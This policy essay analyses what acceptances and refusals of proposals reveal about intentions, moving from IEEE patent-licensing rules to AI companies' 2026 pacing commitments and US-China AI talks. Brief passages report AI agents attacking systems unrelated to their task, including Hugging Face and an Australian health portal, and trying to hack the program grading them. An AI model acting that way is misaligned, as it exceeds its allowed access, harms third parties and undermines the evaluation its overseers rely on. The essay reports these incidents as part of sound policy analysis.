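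Now suppose two bodies are willing to adopt the technology and only one requires a price limit. The owner goes to the other and earns $3 more per device. A body that introduces the requirement alone therefore risks losing technology to its competitors, even if users would be better off under its rule. Lerner and Tirole conclude that regulators would have to impose the requirement on every body.

In their model, patent owners have different reasons to refuse price limits set in advance. Once a standard includes two patents, nobody can use it without both, so the owner of a minor patent can bargain for as much as the owner of a major one. Price limits would prevent this. When competition would keep the total fee below the monopoly price, the owner of the minor patent always prefers to avoid the limits. The owner of the major patent may welcome them, because it would get a larger share of a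 smaller total. A refusal may therefore reveal that a company's technology is easy to replace, not only that the company is greedy.

Events after 2005 largely fit the argument. IEEE members proposed compulsory price limits that year, but the final policy made them optional. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute also chose a voluntary scheme, and by 2011 nobody seemed to have used it. VITA, the exception, may have kept its members because most of them cared more about selling boards than collecting royalties, or because few patents were at stake.

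Lerner and Tirole also explain why an owner that planned to charge a fair fee would have good reason to refuse some commitments. If the companies that pay royalties can bargain over fees while they are designing a standard, they can threaten to leave out any owner who demands more than a token fee. In the model, even a body that gives users and owners equal weight pushes the fee down to nearly zero, because a technology spreads furthest when it is free. Lerner and Tirole propose that owners set their own fee limits independently, and that the body then choose among the technologies without negotiating. VITA's ban on group negotiation follows the same principle.

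### The IEEE's 2015 policy

In 2015 the IEEE made the licensing promise it requests from patent holders more precise. The new policy recommended basing a reasonable fee on the smallest product that uses the invention, which might be a Wi-Fi chip instead of a whole phone. It also barred patent holders who signed from asking courts, in most circumstances, to block a product's sale. Several large patent holders, including Qualcomm, declined to give assurances on these terms.

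In the best-known count of the refusals, 77 percent of letters about Wi-Fi from January 2016 to June 2019 were negative. Contreras had found that most of the IEEE's letters between 2007 and 2010 simply promised FRAND terms, but those letters covered all of its standards. The 77 percent figure comes from a September 2020 Department of Justice letter, quoted in *IEEE 2015 IPR Policy*, a criticism of the policy by the patent licensing company Sisvel. The department relied on other people's reports, and a commentator who opposes the policy wrote in JD Supra's *Is this what awaits?* that the department had cited the commentator's own counts. The letters are public, so anyone can check the count. But one company can send several letters, so the share of companies that refused may not be 77 percent.

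How people classify the letters matters more. Writing on JD Supra, the same critic reported that 75 percent of those submitting letters in roughly the first nine months of 2021 had rejected the 2015 policy. The underlying figures imply this breakdown:

| Answer | Letters |
|---|---|
| Promised licences under the policy that applied before 2015 | 15 |
| Promised licences under the 2015 policy | 6 |
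| Promised nothing | 3 |

Of the 18 letters that the critic counted as rejections, 15 contained a licensing promise. Most of these companies were objecting to the new terms, not to making any commitment. An owner planning to overcharge, like the one planning to charge $5 in the earlier example, could also have signed the older, vaguer promise, so the letters don't rule out such a plan.

An owner that hoped to collect a percentage of the price of every phone had good reason to refuse, since the policy favoured basing royalties on the price of a chip. But an owner planning a moderate fee might also have refused, because the policy would have given it less power over manufacturers that used its invention without paying. Critics say that companies that pay royalties shaped the policy in their own favour, and Sisvel blames the make-up of the IEEE's governing board. If the critics are right, the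 policy is an example of the unfair bargaining that Lerner and Tirole describe. Both kinds of owner would then refuse, as in the last row of the earlier table, so a negative letter would reveal little about which kind had sent it.

People also disagree about whether Wi-Fi suffered. In 2019 ANSI declined to approve two amendments to the Wi-Fi standard, which JD Supra identifies as 802.11ah and 802.11ai. The Department of Justice linked this to the negative letters, and critics add that the policy caused delay and confusion. But the IEEE didn't need ANSI's approval to publish its standards, and it later published those behind Wi-Fi 6 and Wi-Fi 7. The letter counts can't show whether these would have arrived sooner or been better under the old policy. The department's view of the policy had also changed since 2015, when it raised no objection.

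The IEEE revised the policy in 2022, effective January 2023, to allow other ways of calculating a reasonable fee and give patent owners more freedom to go to court. This resembles the test in which Pell removes an obstacle and asks Rusk again. A company that refused the 2015 terms and signed the revised ones was probably objecting to something the IEEE changed, but an owner that plans to overcharge would also find looser terms easier to accept.

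Outsiders can run this test because the IEEE keeps dated, written answers from named companies. IEEE SA's *Records Of IEEE Standards-Related Patent Letters Of Assurance* lists them by standard. Stanley and Stephens (2025) maintain a register for the Wi-Fi working group of the requests its chair has sent and the negative letters the group has heard about. An outsider can compare the two to find companies that never replied. Later royalty demands and lawsuits provide some evidence of what each company had been planning, as they did with Rambus.

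The records have gaps, however. The IEEE doesn't check whether a patent is essential, so a company may be refusing to license something that nobody needs. Most licence fees are also confidential. A group of mobile network operators tried to get around this by having members report their royalty terms to a trusted third party, which gave members only the totals. The third party's role was much like that of the person who holds the firms' information in Balzer and Schneider's veto model. By one account, the royalties for a standard added up to 130 percent of the equipment's price, and some of the reports ran to hundreds of pages, which made them hard to use.

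A public register of requests is much simpler. The organisers of an AI safety code could keep one too, so that there would at least be a dated record if a company failed to reply.

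## Proposals between AI companies

AI companies usually make proposals to one another in essays and social media posts, and rivals reply the same way, sometimes within hours. Few of these exchanges end in a signed document, so the replies are harder to compare than the IEEE's letters of assurance. Vague support and a specific promise can both look like acceptance.

### Promises from 2018 to 2025

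In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI didn't have to give up anything when it made the promise, and it decides for itself whether a rival is close enough or careful enough to qualify. In September 2026, the commentator Karpf wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the AI race. The two companies were still competing hard. Because OpenAI could say that Anthropic didn't meet the condition, it hadn't necessarily broken its promise, but a rival could also learn little from that promise.

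At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies for handling severe risks. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) bars a company from developing or deploying a model if it can't keep the model's risks below its thresholds. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the agreement had no legal force and didn't define the thresholds. A racing developer could therefore sign and set its own thresholds high.

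*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted four more signatories, making twenty, and twelve companies with published policies. At least eight signatories had therefore not yet published one. Because writing a policy takes more work than signing a pledge, the lack of a policy was better evidence of those companies' intentions than their signatures had been, although a small developer might have been slow only because it had few staff.

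Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that don't sign must still obey the Act and show this in some other way, so refusing mostly means extra paperwork and closer attention from regulators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and criticised the rest, especially the part on copyright.

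Because the code has separate chapters, xAI could show which parts it objected to, and its answer is reasonable evidence that safety rules were not its main objection. Meta's refusal is harder to interpret because it covered the whole code. A company worried about copyright lawsuits would have given the same reasons for refusing as one that disliked safety testing. The European Commission gained powers to enforce the Act's rules on these models in August 2026, including fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Signing is an easy way to show compliance, which is now worth more, so a company that signs after that date reveals less about its attitude to safety than one that signed in 2025.

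### From February to August 2026

Starting in 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to train models above a certain level of danger until it had safeguards to match. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to separate the precautions it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take together. It reasoned that stopping alone would do little good while competitors carried on.

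A developer intent on racing would have dropped the old promise when it became inconvenient, but a cautious developer in a stag hunt would also have dropped it once it no longer expected the others to hold back. The change was therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic wanted. Rivals did learn that Anthropic could withdraw a promise that carried no penalty, so they had reason to ask for more than a stated promise the next time.

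In June Anthropic called for the option of a pause in AI development, and OpenAI answered that governments should decide. The same month Amodei published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Axios covered under the headline *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The two companies' views on the role of government were not far apart. But a cautious company might leave the decision to governments because only they can bind every competitor, while a company that wants to race might do so because it expects them to do nothing. The second motive was plausible in the United States, where the White House opposed slowing down. To tell the two motives apart, a rival could check whether OpenAI was lobbying for the decision it said governments should make. OpenAI was doing so by early September, according to Huamani's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).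 It said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements and would work with other developers with or without government support.

AI researchers could also make a conditional pledge, which would bind each of them only if others made it too. This idea dates from May 2026. Suppose Rusk has 100 senior researchers. None would stop work on a dangerous model alone, because Rusk would replace them, but 60 would stop if at least 50 did. Without a pledge, everyone sees 100 people at work and may conclude that nobody objects. A trusted outsider could collect promises in private and announce them only after the fiftieth, so nobody would risk their job by signing early.

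Pell would learn something useful from such a count, because Rusk can't race for long without its researchers, whatever its managers want. But, as with other conditional promises, people could easily sign the pledge if they expected its condition not to be met.

In July senior employees of several leading developers signed a public statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. They cited "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as quoted by the writer Amee Vanderpool. A cautious player in a stag hunt would describe its position the same way. But the signers' employers had not promised anything, and in August the companies were still split over slowing down.

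### The September essay and the replies

On 12 September Amodei asked for much more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. One was that AI had begun to speed up the building of new AI. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task, including those of the company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He proposed three steps:

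1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, regardless of what its rivals did, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of other companies. Evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, so a developer that admits them risks exposing its secrets and would find it harder to break other promises unnoticed. The second step requires more restraint, but Amodei did not offer to have Anthropic take it alone.

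Three rival leaders endorsed the essay within nine hours, by the timeline in Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Others answered over the next few days:

| Company | Answer | Reason or reservation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Altman) | Agreed, and promised to admit evaluators too | Wanted federal standards but would not wait for them |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI (Musk) | "Dario is right" | None given in that post |
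| Google DeepMind (Hassabis) | Called the direction correct | "The details need working through" |
| Microsoft (Nadella) | Welcomed deliberate pacing and liked the idea of evaluators | A handful of companies should not be in control |
| Meta (Zuckerberg) | Rejected a coordinated slowdown | Each developer can and should make its own models safe |
| Nvidia (Huang) | Opposed the slowdown and new laws | Market forces are enough |

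Altman's answer was the most informative of the favourable ones because he promised something others could later check. Musk's support was a surprise, since he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, but a racing developer could have written the same three words. Even "pacing" had no agreed meaning. Two months later, *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) observed that it is easy to say you favour pacing and much harder to defend any particular way of doing it.

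A few days after the replies, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Amodei may therefore have had a good idea of how Altman and Hassabis would reply. If so, the essay was a poor way to learn their intentions, and it was probably aimed mainly at the public, the government and the companies outside those talks.

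Neither open refusal proves that the company behind it was racing. Nvidia sells the chips on which other companies train their models, so a slowdown could reduce its sales whatever Huang thinks of the danger. Zuckerberg said developers already faced "significant liability" for harm and could each slow down if they needed to. Rivals can compare that argument with Meta's conduct. If Meta delays a model on safety grounds, he was probably objecting to coordination. If it never does, even after serious incidents of its own, his argument looks more like an excuse.

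In an interview that summer, Musk had suggested another arrangement in which competitors would get a week or two to test each other's new models. Rivals have the skill to find faults and, he said, an incentive to keep one another honest. They also have an incentive to copy what they see or exaggerate a fault. A cautious developer might refuse to let competitors test its models but still welcome independent evaluators.

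By December two companies had put the first step into practice. In October Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, employee-like access. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto the reports. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays to publication. Musk and Hassabis had made no promise of this kind in their endorsements, but Altman had, and he kept it within about two months. However, an agreed scope may turn out narrower than the access Amodei described.

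Even when a company matches a commitment, it may have other motives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". It may well make those companies safer, but when a company adopts a practice to attract engineers, its rivals don't learn whether it would keep the practice if recruits stopped caring.

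### The antitrust obstacle

American competition law gave companies an innocent reason to refuse Amodei's second step. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly could be one. Amodei had acknowledged this, writing that companies would need a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for a waiver.

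Six days after the essay appeared, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies almost entirely on the executives' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptances, and say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They cite Amodei's remark about a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They want an injunction and triple damages.

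The plaintiffs may lose, because they have to prove an agreement, and companies that each decide independently to do the same thing haven't made one. But the suit changes how to interpret later answers to such proposals. Its four defendants are the companies whose leaders endorsed the essay on the first day. The plaintiffs did not sue Meta or Nvidia, whose leaders had refused, or Microsoft, whose chief executive had given partial support. A company that publicly agrees with a rival's proposal now has reason to expect a lawsuit, and one that says nothing or insists on acting alone is less likely to be sued.

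This legal risk can make even a cautious company refuse, as the fear of exposing secrets can in the earlier screening example. But a company can admit outside evaluators without making any agreement with its competitors, so competition law is a poor excuse for refusing Amodei's first step, though a fairly good one for refusing the second.

Altman said that OpenAI needn't wait for a waiver, which made it harder for the company to blame later inaction on the lack of one. He also gave the plaintiffs a statement to quote. A developer that intended to race could have praised the essay and kept that excuse, so his statement is some evidence that he was sincere. However, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports him as saying that the company could start "addressing AI safety" without an exemption, which falls short of a promise to limit its pace.

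Lawyers disagree with the companies about how large an obstacle competition law is. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing legal routes offer some protection. If a proposer first had the Department of Justice clear its terms, as VITA did, a company that still refused couldn't easily blame competition law.

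Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies went beyond asking for a review and approached Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse and proposed another way to structure safety talks. A narrow waiver is enough for companies that only want to discuss dangerous capabilities, but a broad one would also protect companies that wanted to hold back competition. A rival that refuses to support the broad version may be objecting to that protection.

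### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term he prefers to "artificial intelligence". The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang, with Sundar Pichai for Google and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of controls that developers of frontier models should set up:

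1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team that checks those controls.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no new legal duties, penalties or timetable. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

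These same leaders had disagreed openly about slowing down two weeks earlier, but all of them could sign this document. It doesn't limit the pace of development, so Huang and Zuckerberg gave up nothing they had defended. Anthropic had already promised to admit evaluators, and OpenAI had said it would. A company that had made no such promise could sign and then delay appointing an auditor indefinitely, whereas a company that refused to sign had to do so in front of the president. Cautious and racing developers both had reason to sign, so the six signatures are almost no help in telling them apart.

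The drafting is more informative. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) cites reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg thought of the accord and circulated the draft. The idea came from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Huang then helped gather support, and two of Politico's sources said that he and administration officials also shaped the text. The accord was in effect a counteroffer to Amodei's essay that kept the outside evaluators but dropped the limits on speed. This fits Zuckerberg's earlier claim that he objected to coordination, not safety checks, but it also fits a wish to head off stricter rules with an unenforceable promise. The drafting alone can't distinguish between those motives.

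*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed the accord was only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it a start, but David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, treated the problem as largely solved now that companies were "accepting responsibility". Since the accord allows for later laws, a better test of each company's intentions will be whether it supports or opposes making the four layers legal requirements.

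Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to the text. Not signing is weak evidence of racing, because a racing developer would have found the accord easy to sign. Nadella had also welcomed pacing and evaluators more warmly than Zuckerberg or Huang, who both signed. He had said he worried that a handful of companies would control the process, which could explain why he held back from a pact that one competitor drafted and another promoted.

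It is also unclear whether either company refused in the usual sense. Bezos stopped being Amazon's chief executive in 2021 and may not have been the right person to commit the company. A company might also want its lawyers to read a text that competitors had written within the past week, especially eleven days after the antitrust suit. Amazon had joined the Seoul commitments in 2024, so it was at least willing to sign general safety promises. Outsiders would learn more by asking both companies which of the four layers they already have.

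### The November sequel

On the night of Amodei's September essay, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to make regulation protect the companies it is supposed to control. He added that it might also be a trick for the election season.

Sacks was proposing a test, but it is weaker than he suggested. A sincere company may decline to slow down alone because it expects to lose its position without making anyone safer. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a company calling for a slowdown is seeking capture. Suppose also that 30 percent of sincere companies would slow down alone, compared with 10 percent of those seeking capture. Out of 100 such companies:

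| | Slow down alone | Wait for others |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seeking capture | 4 | 36 |
| 60 sincere | 18 | 42 |
| Share seeking capture | 18% | 46% |

A company that waits looks only slightly more suspicious than before, at 46 percent instead of 40, while one that slows down alone looks much more sincere. So the dare can help a company clear itself, but it can't expose one the way Sacks claimed.

On 30 November Amodei announced steps that partly met it. Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. It wanted the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no particular incident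 prompted the delay. *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (爱范儿, 2026) says Anthropic would wait longer if the work wasn't finished by January.

Anthropic would also try out a waiting period. For 14 days after finishing training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei proposed that the law require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, as one of five principles for legislation. The others cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and government power to block dangerous training or releases.

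How much these steps slow Anthropic down is easier to estimate than how much they cost it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model of AI progress to produce these median delays, which he says are highly uncertain:

| Step | Effect on progress |
|---|---|
| A 60 to 90 day wait, required by law | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 months later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later |
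| Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks later |
| The six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |

The training delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for a different reason, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that is three months ahead could lose half its lead in six weeks. Both views can be right, because a step that barely postpones the danger may still be a considerable setback for the company that takes it. The step's value as a signal depends on how much the company gives up.

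Even so, the commercial cost is uncertain. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as a serious loss, and a racing developer might accept a short delay that pleased them. The staff transfers are probably better evidence of a developer's intentions. Researchers who work on safety for a year aren't improving the next model, which would hurt a racing developer more than a cautious one.

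Outsiders can't easily see when a company starts training a model or what it uses a finished one for, but evaluators inside Anthropic can if their access covers it. The first promise from September therefore makes the later ones more believable, which was its stated purpose.

OpenAI answered the same day. Altman and Brockman published an essay calling on AI companies to set safety standards for superintelligence together and to limit how far it exceeds human intelligence. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) describes these as two principles for the whole industry. Like Amodei's second step in September, they require joint action, so OpenAI has to do little until others agree. OpenAI had done more practical work earlier in the month. It published a framework for managing the safety of a model from training to release, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a common measure of capability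 based on how well a model predicts text. Companies would need a common measure of some kind to verify that everyone was keeping to a limit on the pace of progress.

InfoQ also notes that Amodei credited OpenAI with assessing the risks of its internal training and use of models since the summer. By then, each company had taken some steps before the other. Anthropic would have learned more about OpenAI from a matching delay than from another set of principles, though OpenAI might have had no large training run due to start in those weeks.

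### Seeking caution or advantage

Critics had accused Anthropic of seeking advantage from the start. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, called talk of existential risk the company's marketing department and wrote that the word "frontier" worked like a moat, keeping competitors out. The Trump administration dismissed the request for an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging". Karpf, a milder critic, was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but asked why a company that was ahead and preparing to sell shares should set the pace for everyone.

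An offer to delay seems to be better evidence of caution when it comes from the leader, but only if the leader delays alone. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of OpenAI. If only Anthropic waits six weeks, its lead shrinks to six weeks. If both wait six weeks, the lead stays at three months and Anthropic has more time to earn money from it. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The steps Anthropic took alone are evidence of caution, while its requests for industry-wide limits are consistent with either caution or commercial self-interest.

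New rules can also favour large companies by adding a fixed expense. If evaluators and audits cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in revenue and 20 percent for one with $100 million. Amodei's proposals are aimed at frontier companies, which limits this effect, but a smaller developer that hoped to reach the frontier would still have an innocent reason to oppose them.

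Some details count against the charge of regulatory capture. A company that wanted protection from its regulators would normally ask for a single weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and for immunity if it complies. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei saying instead that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that a company that follows the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Those terms would expose Anthropic, like its competitors, to lawsuits. But they are only requests, and Anthropic could accept a weaker bill later, so its lobbying on actual legislation will be better evidence than the essay.

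Anthropic may sincerely fear the technology and also prefer rules that suit a company in its position, just as governments in arms talks often wanted both stability and advantage. Mowshowitz, who supports much of the plan, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. The proposer's sincerity may matter less to a rival than whether the terms can be changed. Meta or a smaller developer could offer to accept the waiting period if it lasted longer for whichever company was ahead. A leading company concerned mainly about safety would have reason to consider that offer, while one that wanted to protect its lead would probably refuse.

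## Proposals between states on AI

Among governments' proposals to each other about AI, one about nuclear weapons comes closest to a clean test of a competitor's intentions. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France declared that humans would keep control of any decision to use their nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an American arms control official, said that Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Russia made no matching commitment.

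China's acceptance is weak evidence of how it would treat other limits on AI. Hardly any government would want software to start a nuclear war, so the promise required little change in behaviour, and it came with no inspections. China could have made it just as easily whether it was racing in every other use of AI or being cautious. But both governments acknowledge the commitment. The state television report *中美AI “拐点”？* (China Central Television, 2026) lists it among the steps in the two countries' talks on AI.

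China's delay did not reliably show what it wanted. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks with the United States to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. It was also promoting its own nuclear proposal, a mutual promise never to use nuclear weapons first. A government in that position might withhold even a concession that does it no harm. An American official who took China's silence that summer as a refusal would have had to change their mind by November.

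Russia's silence is harder to interpret. Refusing a promise that requires a state to give up so little could suggest that Russia had something to hide, but Russia also had reason to turn down almost any American request because the United States was arming Ukraine against it. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders, and a public promise might have led to questions about how much of it is automatic.

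Russia had another opportunity to address AI in November 2026, when its president issued a joint declaration with those of China and the United States in Shenzhen. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they agreed that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war and promised talks on nuclear risks, without setting a date. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists the other contents as UN reform, fuel supplies and limits on international courts. If that list is complete, the declaration contains nothing on AI. Russia may have rejected a clause on AI, or nobody may have proposed one.

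### Declarations that China or the United States declined

Both powers have proposed commitments on AI and both have declined them:

| Proposal | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launches, 2022–24 | Proposed it | Affirmed it in November 2024 |
| Seoul blueprint on military AI, September 2024 | Endorsed | Declined |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Declined | Signed |
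| World AI cooperation organisation, July 2025 | Rejected global governance of AI | Proposed it |
| A Coruña declaration on military AI, February 2026 | Declined | Declined |
| Channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | Proposed an alert system | Agreed to a channel |

The Seoul and A Coruña documents came from the REAIM summits, a series of conferences on the responsible use of AI by armed forces. About 60 countries endorsed the nonbinding Seoul blueprint. China attended but didn't endorse it, and its foreign ministry said only that China would stay open and constructive. The blueprint included a provision on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a principle Xi affirmed in Lima two months later. China evidently objected to something about the document or the setting, but it was willing to accept that principle.

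In A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did. Some delegates attributed the low number to tension between the United States and its European allies. The United States had endorsed the Seoul text under Joe Biden but declined to sign the A Coruña text under Donald Trump 17 months later, so its earlier endorsement was no longer a guide to its behaviour.

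The Paris statement called for inclusive and sustainable AI and dealt only lightly with its dangers. The United States, which wanted fewer rules, declined to sign, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain, which had hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023, also declined, complaining that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. A list of signatories doesn't show that the two governments refused for different reasons.

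Speaking in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in that city, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Three days earlier the United States had published a plan for AI that included countering Chinese influence in international bodies. In September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

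Neither the proposal nor the American response is good evidence about restraint. China would have gained influence by hosting the organisation and didn't offer to limit its own development. The United States objected to global governance, whoever ran it. Kratsios repeated the objection after agreeing to talks with China in 2026. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that he supported dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance".

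Both powers have been more willing to accept an idea when they negotiated it directly with each other. If either government wants to learn whether the other would accept a limit on AI, it should therefore avoid attaching the limit to a new institution or to a long declaration that its own allies wrote.

### The 2026 summits

When Trump received Xi in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same two outcomes as the American announcement. Neither government agreed to limit AI development. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American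 leadership.

Either side could accept these terms whether it was racing or cautious, so the agreement itself doesn't show which it is. How the two governments use the channel could reveal more, because reporting an incident means admitting a failure to a rival. However, the American announcement doesn't define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it's also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A government that doesn't report an event can therefore say it was too minor.

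A government may also stay silent because it doesn't know that anything has happened. China Central Television reports that one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health agency's data portal in June. OpenAI discovered this in August and told Australia on 10 September. If a company can take two months to notice such an intrusion, a government that relies on companies' reports could fail to use the channel without meaning to hide anything. The two sides could make silence more informative by agreeing on a few events that both must report, such as an AI agent entering the other government's computers, with a deadline that starts when the company finds out.

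On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that the United States and China expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command of them. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, while Trump named AI, farming and energy as areas for more cooperation. The account doesn't mention testing methods or a separate session of the dialogue, so it doesn't show whether officials held the planned exchange.

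The next day, Bessent described a more specific result. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account doesn't mention a military agreement. Xi may have accepted the principle without wanting to publicise it, or Bessent may have read too much into Xi's general remark about human control. Until China confirms the agreement, as its state television has confirmed the one in Lima, Bessent's account is weak evidence of what China accepted.

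The wording also leaves a lot open. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. CNN reported, and China Central Television retold, a case in which a chatbot helped an American military analyst write a report that wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. American forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer checked the report. A human would still have been involved if the officer had approved the boarding without checking, so human involvement does not by itself prevent this kind of mistake.

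### Whether to offer China a slowdown

Limits on the pace of development, like those that Amodei called for in September, would require much more of both sides. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a Continuations blog post written before the September summit, proposes a deal in which the United States and China would limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each could build. The post argues that even a crude limit would delay AI companies considerably, because they need enormous amounts of extra computing power to automate their own research.

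Supporters can add that the United States would learn something however China answered. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports a similar argument from former American officials, who say safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A formal offer might reveal more than talks, because China would have to decide whether to give something up.

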